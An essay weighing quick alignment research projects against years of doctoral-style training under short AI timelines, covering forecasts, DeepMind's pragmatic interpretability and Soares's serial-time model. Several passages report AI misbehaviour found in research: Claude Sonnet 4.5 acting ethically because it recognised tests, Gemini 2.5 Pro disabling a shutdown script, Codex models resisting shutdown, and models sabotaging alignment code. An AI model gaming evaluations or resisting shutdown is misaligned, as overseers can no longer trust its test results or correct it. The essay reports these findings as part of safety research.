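# Sprint research or long apprenticeship: how short AI timelines bear on the choice in alignment

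## The choice between quick projects and long training

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. People who want to work on it have to decide how long to train and how long their projects should run, and both decisions get harder if very powerful AI may arrive soon. One example is a graduate who finishes a master's degree in computer science in December 2026. She programs well, knows a fair amount of mathematics, and thinks AI may transform the world by about the end of 2029. She can join a hackathon next weekend, apply for a twelve-week research fellowship that starts in the spring, or apply for a doctorate that would begin in the autumn of 2027 and, if it takes five years, end in 2032.

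The hackathon and the fellowship finish well before the date that worries her, according to her forecast, and the doctorate finishes almost three years after it. Timing alone doesn't settle the choice, because a hackathon may teach her too little to be of use, a doctoral student can do valuable work long before she graduates, and the forecast may be wrong. Funders face the same choice on a larger scale, since the money for one doctorate would pay for several fellowships.

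### The terms

The graduate has short timelines, meaning that she thinks transformative AI is likely within a few years rather than decades. Transformative AI is AI that could change civilisation as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord's examples in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026, include AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursued goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people usually want their plans to produce results before it, and events will probably disrupt plans that would produce results later. He admits that the threshold is vague, and compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can plan for from the valley even though they can't name the minute they walked into it.

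Sprint research is meant to produce a usable result in anywhere from days to a few months. Its shortest common form is the hackathon, where small teams work through a weekend and hand in a few pages and some code, typically a prototype or a first measurement. Other sprints last for weeks and end in a technical note or a short paper.

A short fellowship is a mentored research programme of about three months, which some programmes extend by another six to twelve months. A fellow usually works on one project, on a question the mentor proposed or at least approved, and aims to produce one paper or technical report.

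A long apprenticeship is several years of training and focused work, usually under an experienced researcher, before or while the apprentice works on a deep problem. The standard example is a doctorate, which takes roughly three to six years, depending on the country and the student, and produces a thesis and often several papers. A junior post in a good research group can serve the same purpose. Ord lists doctorates, foundational research and the training of promising students among things that can bring large benefits, but only after several years.

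Over those years the apprentice's role should change. A newcomer normally starts as a research contributor, carrying out experiments or proofs within a direction someone else has set. A research lead chooses the question, is responsible for the argument for why it matters, and directs others. To do that well, a lead needs research taste, the ability to tell promising questions and methods from unpromising ones before the results are in.

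### Two choices that debate tends to merge

The length of a project is separate from the length of a person's training before she leads one, though arguments about sprints and depth often treat the two as the same. An expert can do a quick project and a beginner can join a slow one, so there are four combinations. The following cases are invented but fairly ordinary.

Suppose a researcher with ten years' experience reads about a new lie detector for language models. The detector is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. He suspects that the classifier has learned to recognise certain topics rather than lying, so he writes a few hundred true and false statements on the same topics, runs the classifier on them, and publishes a short note. The project takes him two weeks, but most of its value comes from his initial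 suspicion, which draws on years of experience.

The graduate can also do a two-week project. She takes a public test for sycophancy (the tendency of a language model to agree with whatever its user seems to believe), runs it on five recent models and reports the scores. Her mentor picked the test. She can do this competently in her first month because the question, the method and the standard of success were already decided.

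A senior theorist's five-year agenda might be to derive an upper limit on how often a network will behave dangerously in situations nobody has tested, using only the network's parameters. After two years, he may have little to show except failed definitions.

Finally, the graduate might take up the theorist's problem as his doctoral student. At first she is a contributor and works through small cases that he assigns. By the fourth year she may lead a part of the agenda herself. Her project and her training run side by side here, which is probably why the two choices so often look like one. (A novice could also attack the five-year problem alone, with nobody to tell her which definitions others have already tried. That is a different bet, and a worse-informed one.)

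How long a project should take and how long a researcher should train are separate questions. If two-week projects by experts turn out to be very valuable, we still can't conclude that a novice should skip her training. And if some problems need five years, it doesn't follow that everyone who works on them needs five years of preparation. A fellow could spend three months computing examples for a theorist and be of real help.

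Project length also depends on how the work can be divided. Some work is parallelisable, meaning that more people can finish it sooner by sharing it. Five people can test five models in about the time one person needs to test one. Other work needs serial time, the calendar years it takes however many people join, because each step depends on the last. The theorist can't write his third definition until he has seen how the second one fails. Training seems to be at least partly serial too, since ten novices with six months of study each are not equivalent to one researcher with five years of experience.

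### Forecasts as of late 2026

The graduate's figure of three years is a guess, and professional AI forecasters' guesses differ by decades, partly because they disagree and partly because they are predicting when different events will happen.

The least demanding of the main milestones is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group kept that milestone in its August update, but its November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on two later ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working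 without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosts a question on when someone will devise, test and announce the first general AI system. *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors that question on another site, Manifold, and uses the same criteria. Among other things, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which it has to pass as human by text, image and audio while judges try to expose it as a machine.

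The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

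| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Brendan Halstead) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
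| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forethought (Toby Ord) | Earlier in 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute (superforecasters) | June 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | June 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | Median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |

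Two of these forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel's dates apply only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the conditional 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is crude, because both figures are medians, but it suggests that the experts' unconditional probability is nearer 40% than 50%.

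A date like mid-2028 can be derived from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project gave this measure the most weight in August. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a fixed interval and calculates when uplift will reach the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting there moves the date to the spring of 2030.

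In August the group's forecasts were only slightly shorter than in April, but by November they had shortened considerably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had until then put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Now every author thinks it will probably arrive in 2027.

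A forecast that moves this far largely because of one report can move back. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published in a hurry and warn that they may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

Other commentators have been more reserved. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the revision goes in the right direction but somewhat too far. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the underlying extrapolations, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work AI does there. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could handle in OpenAI's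 work grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, which has not released comparably detailed figures, and Naam uses little or no data from that company, so the two sides are to some extent describing different companies.

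Opinion on Metaculus has shifted more gradually. The median user forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033 in late October 2025 and November 2030 a year later. The later dates moved most, with the upper quartile shifting from June 2045 to October 2036.

The graduate's date of 2029 is later than the AI Futures Project's current date for automated research, about a year earlier than the Metaculus median, and far earlier than the panel's. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He and the panel gave their figures months before METR's report and may have changed their minds since.

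### Three positions and five disputes

Some people would tell the graduate to start on quick, narrow projects at once, and would have programmes bring newcomers into research within weeks. Others hold that the most important problems need years of focused work, so somebody has to begin the long training now. A third group would have her start deep work that she may never finish, taking care to leave it in a form that later AI systems can continue.

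These people read the timeline forecasts differently, mainly in how much weight they give to the later years. They disagree about how long someone like her must train before leading research, and about what short projects have produced so far. They also disagree about crowding out, where quick work takes people, money, mentoring or attention that deep work would have had. And they expect different things from AI research assistants, systems that do part of the research, from writing code to running whole experiments. Such assistants might let her do serious work years earlier than her predecessors could, or they might take over the tasks that novices now learn from.

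## The case for quick, narrow projects and fast onboarding

### Results that arrive in time

If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, as the graduate expects, a finding published in 2031 can't change how anyone built it. A finding from the autumn of 2029 may also be too late, because a developer has to hear of it, try it on its own models and work it into its training or safety checks. If that takes six months, she has about two and a half years to produce something useful. By then, she would be finishing the second year of a doctorate begun in the autumn of 2027. In the same time she could complete eight or nine twelve-week projects, with breaks in between, and she would lose three months if one failed.

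The possibility of short timelines can justify quick projects even if nobody is sure when AGI will arrive. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what neural networks compute internally, says it doesn't know when that will be. But it thinks arrival within two to five years is likely enough to justify favouring projects that would produce results by then, because it considers an early arrival the scenario most worth trying to influence.

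A deadline can only rule out work that would take too long, though. It gives no reason to think that a twelve-week project will achieve anything, and someone convinced that only a ten-year theory will help can only hope that the deadline is far enough away. People who favour quick work therefore need arguments about what it can do.

### More teams at once

One of these arguments is that if the existing teams need more years than remain, perhaps more teams should work in parallel. Ryan Kidd gave five reasons for this in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023). He wrote the memo as a list of discussion points, so each reason is only a line or two long. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors.

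He starts from the concern that short timelines may not leave existing teams enough serial time. He also wants a portfolio of agendas whose failures aren't correlated. Suppose ten agendas each have a one in ten chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. New teams help here only if they try something different, so this argument supports bringing in newcomers with their own ideas much more strongly than adding people to existing projects.

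Kidd also described the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers had not yet settled on basic concepts and methods, and concluded that it needed more plans, especially for the worst case. He said that many new funders were looking for chief executives and technical heads, and might choose worse ones if no knowledgeable people who cared about alignment were available. He also thought that alignment organisations should stay small, because an organisation that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. If he is right, growth has to come from new organisations.

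Only the point about serial time depends on when powerful AI arrives. The other points would favour more parallel work even with thirty years to go, so the case is stronger than one based on the deadline alone. Some of it is now dated, however. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from 2026, suggests that language model alignment is arguably becoming paradigmatic, since researchers now share some theories, standard techniques and tools. The same memo also argues that the field is mainly short of research leads, who are harder to train than contributors, so more newcomers will not necessarily lead to more teams.

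### Early tests and easy experiments

Quick projects also get tested sooner, and researchers whose work goes untested can fool themselves for a long time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda says the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Each is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few components, in the hope that each component will match a concept a person can name. In the first half of the year, the team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the activations and how few components they needed. The scores improved, but Nanda doesn't think he learned much in those months. A perfect reproduction would have been a triumph, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered.

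The team then tested the autoencoders on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable components would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind describes them as good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including internal signals for whether the model knows any facts about a particular name. The team decided that the technique was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it, and doubts it could have concluded this with any confidence from the reproduction scores.

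That is good evidence for testing often but weaker evidence for short projects. A five-year project can include monthly tests if its subject allows them. Researchers can also spend an entire three-month project pursuing a meaningless score. But when a short project ends, the people involved at least have to decide whether to continue.

Current models also give researchers plenty to test. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour came out at 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. They then subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the model's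 activations while it worked. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. (Anyone using this method has to check that the vector really does suppress test awareness and doesn't cause the bad behaviour by some other route.)

Nanda says that a year earlier nobody could have studied such behaviour empirically, because models weren't capable enough to show it. New models keep showing new behaviours, and often nobody has properly tried the standard methods on them. The simplest methods also need little computing power, which helps people outside the big companies. The graduate might well be the first person to run a sensible experiment on a behaviour that appeared a few months earlier, even though she couldn't hope to improve on ten years of theory in her first spring.

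### Findings that go stale

The same turnover is a problem for slow work. A doctoral student who sets out in 2027 to explain one behaviour of one model may submit a thesis in 2032 about a system that nobody has used for years. Methods can become outdated too. Google DeepMind reports that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter now, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. It also holds studies of very small models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard than other projects, because their findings may not hold for larger models.

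Theoretical work can become obsolete too. Before chatbots became widespread in late 2022, many alignment researchers were thinking about systems trained entirely by reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They worried that nobody could specify human values in full detail in a reward formula. Language models then learned a great deal about human values from ordinary text. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats the old worry as obsolete for such models, although whether a model cares about the values it can describe remains as serious a problem as before.

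But quick findings also go out of date quickly. If the graduate spends a fortnight measuring sycophancy in five models, her table is incomplete as soon as a sixth comes out. The argument clearly favours speed when somebody needs an answer about a particular model by a particular date, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. In other cases it favours questions whose answers will still be useful after the model is replaced, and many of those take a long time to answer. Google DeepMind's team partly agrees, since it thinks that most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about methods, because facts about a model very different from future systems are seldom directly useful.

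### Counting person-years

The last argument rests on the assumption that alignment requires a certain number of person-years of work. If so, finishing in time depends on how quickly the field can supply them, and a newcomer who starts contributing after three months supplies more before 2029 than one who starts after five years.

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how difficult alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to put person-years on that scale, using Fermi estimates (rough calculations built from several guesses) that language models produced. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, mostly of work by boiler inspectors. Its estimate for Apollo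 and all the rocketry that led up to it was 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years.

The count for alignment starts in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky first wrote on the subject. Claude and ChatGPT relied mainly on Stephen McAleese's 2025 tally of full-time safety researchers, which they had to adjust for the academics, part-timers and others it leaves out. Claude's estimates ranged from 3,800 to 12,600 person-years and ChatGPT's from 3,500 to 26,000, and the author could find no clear reason for the gap. He added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how networks learn, then took the lowest and highest totals, which gave a range of about 3,600 to 27,000 with a geometric mean near 10,000.

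Claude had estimated 5,000 to 7,500 under McAleese's stricter definition. The low end for the broader definition is below 5,000, which can't be right and gives some idea of how noisy the method is.

The author next compares how much progress each field had made after equal effort. Steam-engine safety had taken 3,600 person-years by about 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and much of thermodynamics, and 27,000 by about 1900, when the work was nearly finished. Rocketry reached the same totals around 1945 and 1954, and its best product at both dates was a missile that could fly 200 miles. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at the same level of effort but more advanced than rocketry was, so he expects the total effort required to fall between theirs. His gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one leaves out the laborious detailed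 work at the end.

He then asks how much more the field will do in five years. McAleese's data suggest that it grows by roughly 20% a year. After many years of such growth, everything done so far amounts to about five and a half years' work at the present rate. Five more years of the same growth would add about eight years' worth and bring the total to two and a half times what it is now. If growth jumped to 50% and stayed there, the field would add about sixteen years' worth and finish with four times the present total. The essay makes this calculation only for five years, but it is easy to extend:

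| Years from now | 10% done today, 20% growth | 10% done today, 50% growth | 20% done today, 20% growth | 20% done today, 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 21% | 35% | 41% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 62% | Finished | Finished | Finished |

Based on these figures, the essay urges the field to more than double its growth rate. It recommends putting more money into mentoring, training programmes and grants for people changing careers, even if that means doing less research now. There seems to be no shortage of candidates, since applications to MATS rose from 460 for summer 2023 to over 1,220 for summer 2024. The author thinks the field is short of money and that this problem can be solved.

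Counting person-years strongly supports fast onboarding if transformative AI is five to ten years away, but gives it little support if transformative AI is three years away, because growth needs time to compound. In the three-year row, more than doubling the growth rate would have moved the field only from 17% to 21% by the graduate's date, whereas at ten years it makes a very large difference.

The calculation also treats every person-year as equal, although the extra ones would come mostly from beginners, and it assumes that the field can reach the total. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence so far doesn't rule out difficulty on the scale of Apollo. Starting from 10,000 person-years, the field would need about sixteen years to match Apollo's total at 50% growth and about thirty-two at 20%. If alignment resembles P versus NP, extra people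 may hardly help at all, because solving such problems takes an idea that few people are equipped to have. AI assistance could change all of these calculations, but in a comment on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* its author says he assumed that such assistance would stay more limited in alignment than elsewhere, since misaligned models have already sabotaged alignment code in experiments.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

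The best-known case of a research group reorganising itself along these lines is the Google DeepMind team that had worked on sparse autoencoders. The team originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, so that a person could see what a model was computing and why. In December 2025 it announced that over the past year it had given up that aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field's vision probably dead. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff across the field now work in the pragmatic style.

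The method starts from a "North Star", a goal that would bring safe AGI closer but that nobody can test yet. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when they notice a test. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that should track the goal. For this North Star, the proxy was to suppress test awareness in a model like Sonnet 4.5 and see whether its behaviour changed. The team judges a proxy by whether success at it would convince them that they had moved towards the goal. A proxy can also test researchers' understanding of a model. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal had to find it.

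Some projects start from curiosity, without a proxy task. For these, the team sets a time limit in advance, usually two weeks. Every few days the researchers ask themselves what they have found, and at the end they look for a task that would validate it, preferably with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they drop the approach or try another. They may extend the limit, but they advise against extending it more than once.

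They also begin with the simplest method that might work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. That looked like self-preservation. Instead of opening up the network, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there, because the question was answered. (Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that sentence.)

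The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives two reasons for emphasising feedback: AGI might arrive in two to five years, and research with frequent feedback makes faster progress per unit of effort. The team believes the second reason would hold even if AGI were twenty years away, and says either reason would be enough to justify some of the approach. It also cites the new behaviours of recent models and its disappointment with the progress of the ambitious programme, and it now considers the strongest argument to be that the new approach seems to work. The team's example therefore supports the argument from feedback more than the argument from the deadline.

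It also applies less to beginners than to experts, because these were experienced researchers choosing shorter projects, like the man with the lie detector in the earlier example. Their advice for newcomers is cautious. They think curiosity-driven work is harder and needs more research taste, and they often recommend that early-stage researchers pick a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days and then reconsider. This gives a beginner some structure while her own judgment develops, which is perhaps the best argument for fast onboarding.

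The Google DeepMind team also describes Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which works differently. Lindsey's researchers tend to play with a model until something interesting turns up, and they use objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. In one project, they started with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to it. They might have found nothing if they had started from a proxy task. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has great research taste and early access to new models, and doubts that many readers have either.

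### Replies to the pragmatic turn

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for his team. He compares pragmatic work to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a few bits of possibly misleading information. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can show at once how many of your assumptions were wrong. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be either honest or scheming. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from present models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a fix works are more likely to foresee its failure.

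Gao argues that ambitious interpretability also provides good feedback, because it has good measures of progress. One is to identify a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces some behaviour, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 the best-known circuit for a simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that each comprise 64 channels. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, because his team trains new models designed to be interpretable, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model. Every technique in the field still scores zero on the strictest measures, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress.

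His best point about the choice between sprints and depth is that frequent measurement is compatible with a distant goal, though this doesn't settle whether the goal is attainable. One commenter objected that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for less is doing pragmatic interpretability, even if they call it something else. Another defended the ambitious programme but judged its promise by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour added. On the graduate's forecast, most of those ten years fall after the date she is worried about.

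Yogesh makes a different criticism in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), about what happens when researchers chase a metric. He distinguishes two measures of progress, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behaviour. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to keep both, but Yogesh expects the second to displace the first, because improvement in a number is the easiest kind of progress to recognise. Interpretability researchers would then do the extra work of studying the network's internals while competing on results with people who skip it, and methods that taught them something but lost to simpler ones would be abandoned. His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that users can't trace an explanation to any particular part of an activation, and that the text may describe structure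 that isn't there.

The example shows that a tool can be useful without explaining much, but showing that metrics drive out understanding across the field would take evidence about which projects researchers abandoned and why. Google DeepMind's hidden-goal task also partly answers this worry, because its score measures understanding. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the turn, raises a more modest version of the worry, which is that the harder people optimise a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the goal. The DeepMind team agrees, and gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly because it catches models that openly write about lying, but misses the ones that deceive strategically.

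Richard, a critic of much recent safety work, raised the most far-reaching objection in a comment on the announcement. He doubted that people make important discoveries by asking what will have the most impact or pay off within ten years. In a version he called provocative, he argued that nobody could have supplied a theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to the desired result) for the greatest breakthroughs in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what mechanics or evolution would do for the world before they had worked out either. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, and that many people think such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

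Newton and Darwin are examples chosen because they succeeded. They show that great discoveries can come without a plan for their use, but not how many equally curious people spent a lifetime and found nothing, which a field with a few years left would need to know. The team thinks the objection may well be right about where breakthroughs come from, and would like some of the field to keep working that way. But it suspects that curiosity-driven research already attracts too many people, because researchers enjoy it most.

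## The case for years of focused work

The case for long projects starts from the claim that some alignment work needs serial time, which extra people can't shorten. On such work, ten people working for a year don't get as far as one person working for ten, so it doesn't make sense to add up person-years. A field that waits until the problem is urgent may then have too few years left, even if it has plenty of researchers.

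### Work that recruits can't hurry

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, turned this claim into a toy model in 2022. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 good researchers could finish them in five years. (Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 calendar years each.

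Twenty people need fifty years to do all this. Forty people need 25, because four of them can take a long piece each while the other 36 each do five short pieces in a row. With more than forty people, the short pieces are finished sooner, but the whole job still takes 25 years.

| Researchers | Short pieces finished | Long pieces finished |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Year 50 | Year 25 |
| 40 | Year 25 | Year 25 |
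| 64 | Year 15 | Year 25 |
| 184 | Year 5 | Year 25 |
| 1,840 | Year 5 | Year 25 |

Soares was arguing against researchers who defended work that made AI more capable by saying that it advanced alignment even more. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and such work brings it two years closer. The long pieces of alignment research need 25 years but now get only 24, so the field fails even if the work also supplies all 900 person-years of the other research. His practical advice was therefore to stop using up the time that remains. He wanted many more people in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agents are, but was too pessimistic about it to want everyone there. He did not take the further step of arguing that newcomers should train for years.

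His rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of work apart was that the closer a project is to observing how existing systems behave, the more easily people can divide it up. Many researchers could study a single artificial mind at once, provided its makers had built it to be comprehensible. Work that depends on having the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial.

### Why concepts might take a generation

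Soares expected alignment to include long stretches of work that must be done in sequence, based on his reading of the history of mathematics and physics. In his view, a field often grows up around concepts that are slightly wrong. The people who built it know it too well to start again, but their students learn the half-finished theory young. Some of those students gain the technical skill to see where it fails while they are still young enough to look at the problem in a new way. He saw this pattern in mathematical analysis, the foundations of mathematics, and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough however many people join the field, and Soares considered even 25 years optimistic.

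Quantum theory fits his account well. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the following year, published the first consistent version of quantum mechanics in 1925. But general relativity, which Soares also cites as work that needs a researcher to withdraw and think, took Albert Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. Both theories are famous successes, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical conceptual problem takes.

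Soares had another reason, drawn from watching his own field. He said that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time, because each new person with real vision set off in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the theorist Paul Christiano had separate programmes, and when John Wentworth arrived with a third, he didn't speed up either of them. Good colleagues and administrative help might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed each time. If every programme would eventually succeed but takes thirty years, the field finishes thirty years after the first one began, however many others start later.

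The minimum time each agenda needs limits the argument for more teams. Ten independent agendas make it more likely that at least one works, but if each needs 25 years, none will have worked by 2029. One commenter on Soares's argument simulated a field where a few bets produce enormous results and most produce little, and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of bets. He concluded that many parallel bets can be well worth making even when each needs a minimum amount of time.

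Economists have recently begun to study similar limits. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory can at least double its output by doubling all its inputs, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea. More researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. He imagines a robot factory that calls in every engineer alive to double its productivity. They couldn't do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next one.

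Trammell writes about AI research in general, and about what happens after machines take it over, so he has no figure for alignment. He says hardly anyone has studied how well research can be divided among researchers. One experiment he proposes is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measure how progress grows with the number of agents. Until someone does something similar for alignment, Soares's 25 years should be read as an illustration rather than an estimate.

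### The model with three years left

On the graduate's forecast, the model doesn't support deep work. By the end of 2029, researchers who start now will be 12% of the way through each 25-year piece, and nobody will have finished a five-year piece. Taken literally, the model implies that everything fails, including her doctorate. Even on the expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, a 25-year piece begun today would finish a year too late.

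Soares acknowledged that decades of further work would take longer than his median forecast allowed, but he thought that if things do go well, there will probably turn out to have been more time. On this view, people should plan for the futures in which their plan can work. That approach is reasonable, but its value depends on how likely those futures are and on whether quicker work could achieve anything in the others.

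Deep work looks better if the serial pieces take less than 25 years. A piece that takes eight, as general relativity did, would be done in 2034, which is too late for the graduate's date but four years before Ord's median of 2038. Some long problems are also already partly done. A theorist fifteen years into a 25-year problem has ten left, and the worst outcome would be for the work to lapse when he retires or loses his funding. That would give the graduate much more reason to join a well-advanced agenda than to start her own.

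### Objections and replies

The claim that safety research is hard to divide is older than Soares's model. When someone asked for its source in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, one answer pointed to an essay by Yudkowsky on whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of building friendly AI. Another pointed to a podcast interview in which Christiano appeared to reject the claim.

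In 2022 a critic pointed out that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial of all human activities. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. Soares's side replied that the choice of examples was deliberate. Engineers can divide up a problem once they know what a solution would look like, and nobody yet knew this for alignment, even in principle. Once somebody had worked that out, the field could use a great deal of engineering talent at once.

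That reply fits today's language models less well, because researchers have standard methods for them and can divide the work of improving those methods. But Soares's side was talking about far more capable systems, and it is still an open question whether aligning those has become an engineering problem.

A different objection was that the field may not need a full theory. Alignment might be more like a craft, a set of methods that work for AI of a certain ability though nobody can say exactly why. If AI improves slowly enough, researchers could use aligned systems of roughly human ability to help them extend the craft to each new generation, always staying a little ahead. The commenter who proposed this called it "alignment escape velocity". He admitted that it would probably take coordination to keep anyone from building a system more powerful than the craft could handle.

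Soares doubted that there would be time, because he expected a handful of years at most between the first weak AGI and the end of the period in which research could help. He also argued elsewhere that AI would go through what he called a sharp left turn, in which a system becomes generally capable, its abilities carry over to new situations much better than its alignment does, and methods that had worked until then break. The craft would then fail at the step people need it for. It has a much better chance if ability keeps rising smoothly, as it largely has so far.

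The commenter was 24, and despite his argument he expected to spend at least the first decade of his career looking for a comprehensive theory. He thought this was where he personally could matter most, and it sounded fun to him.

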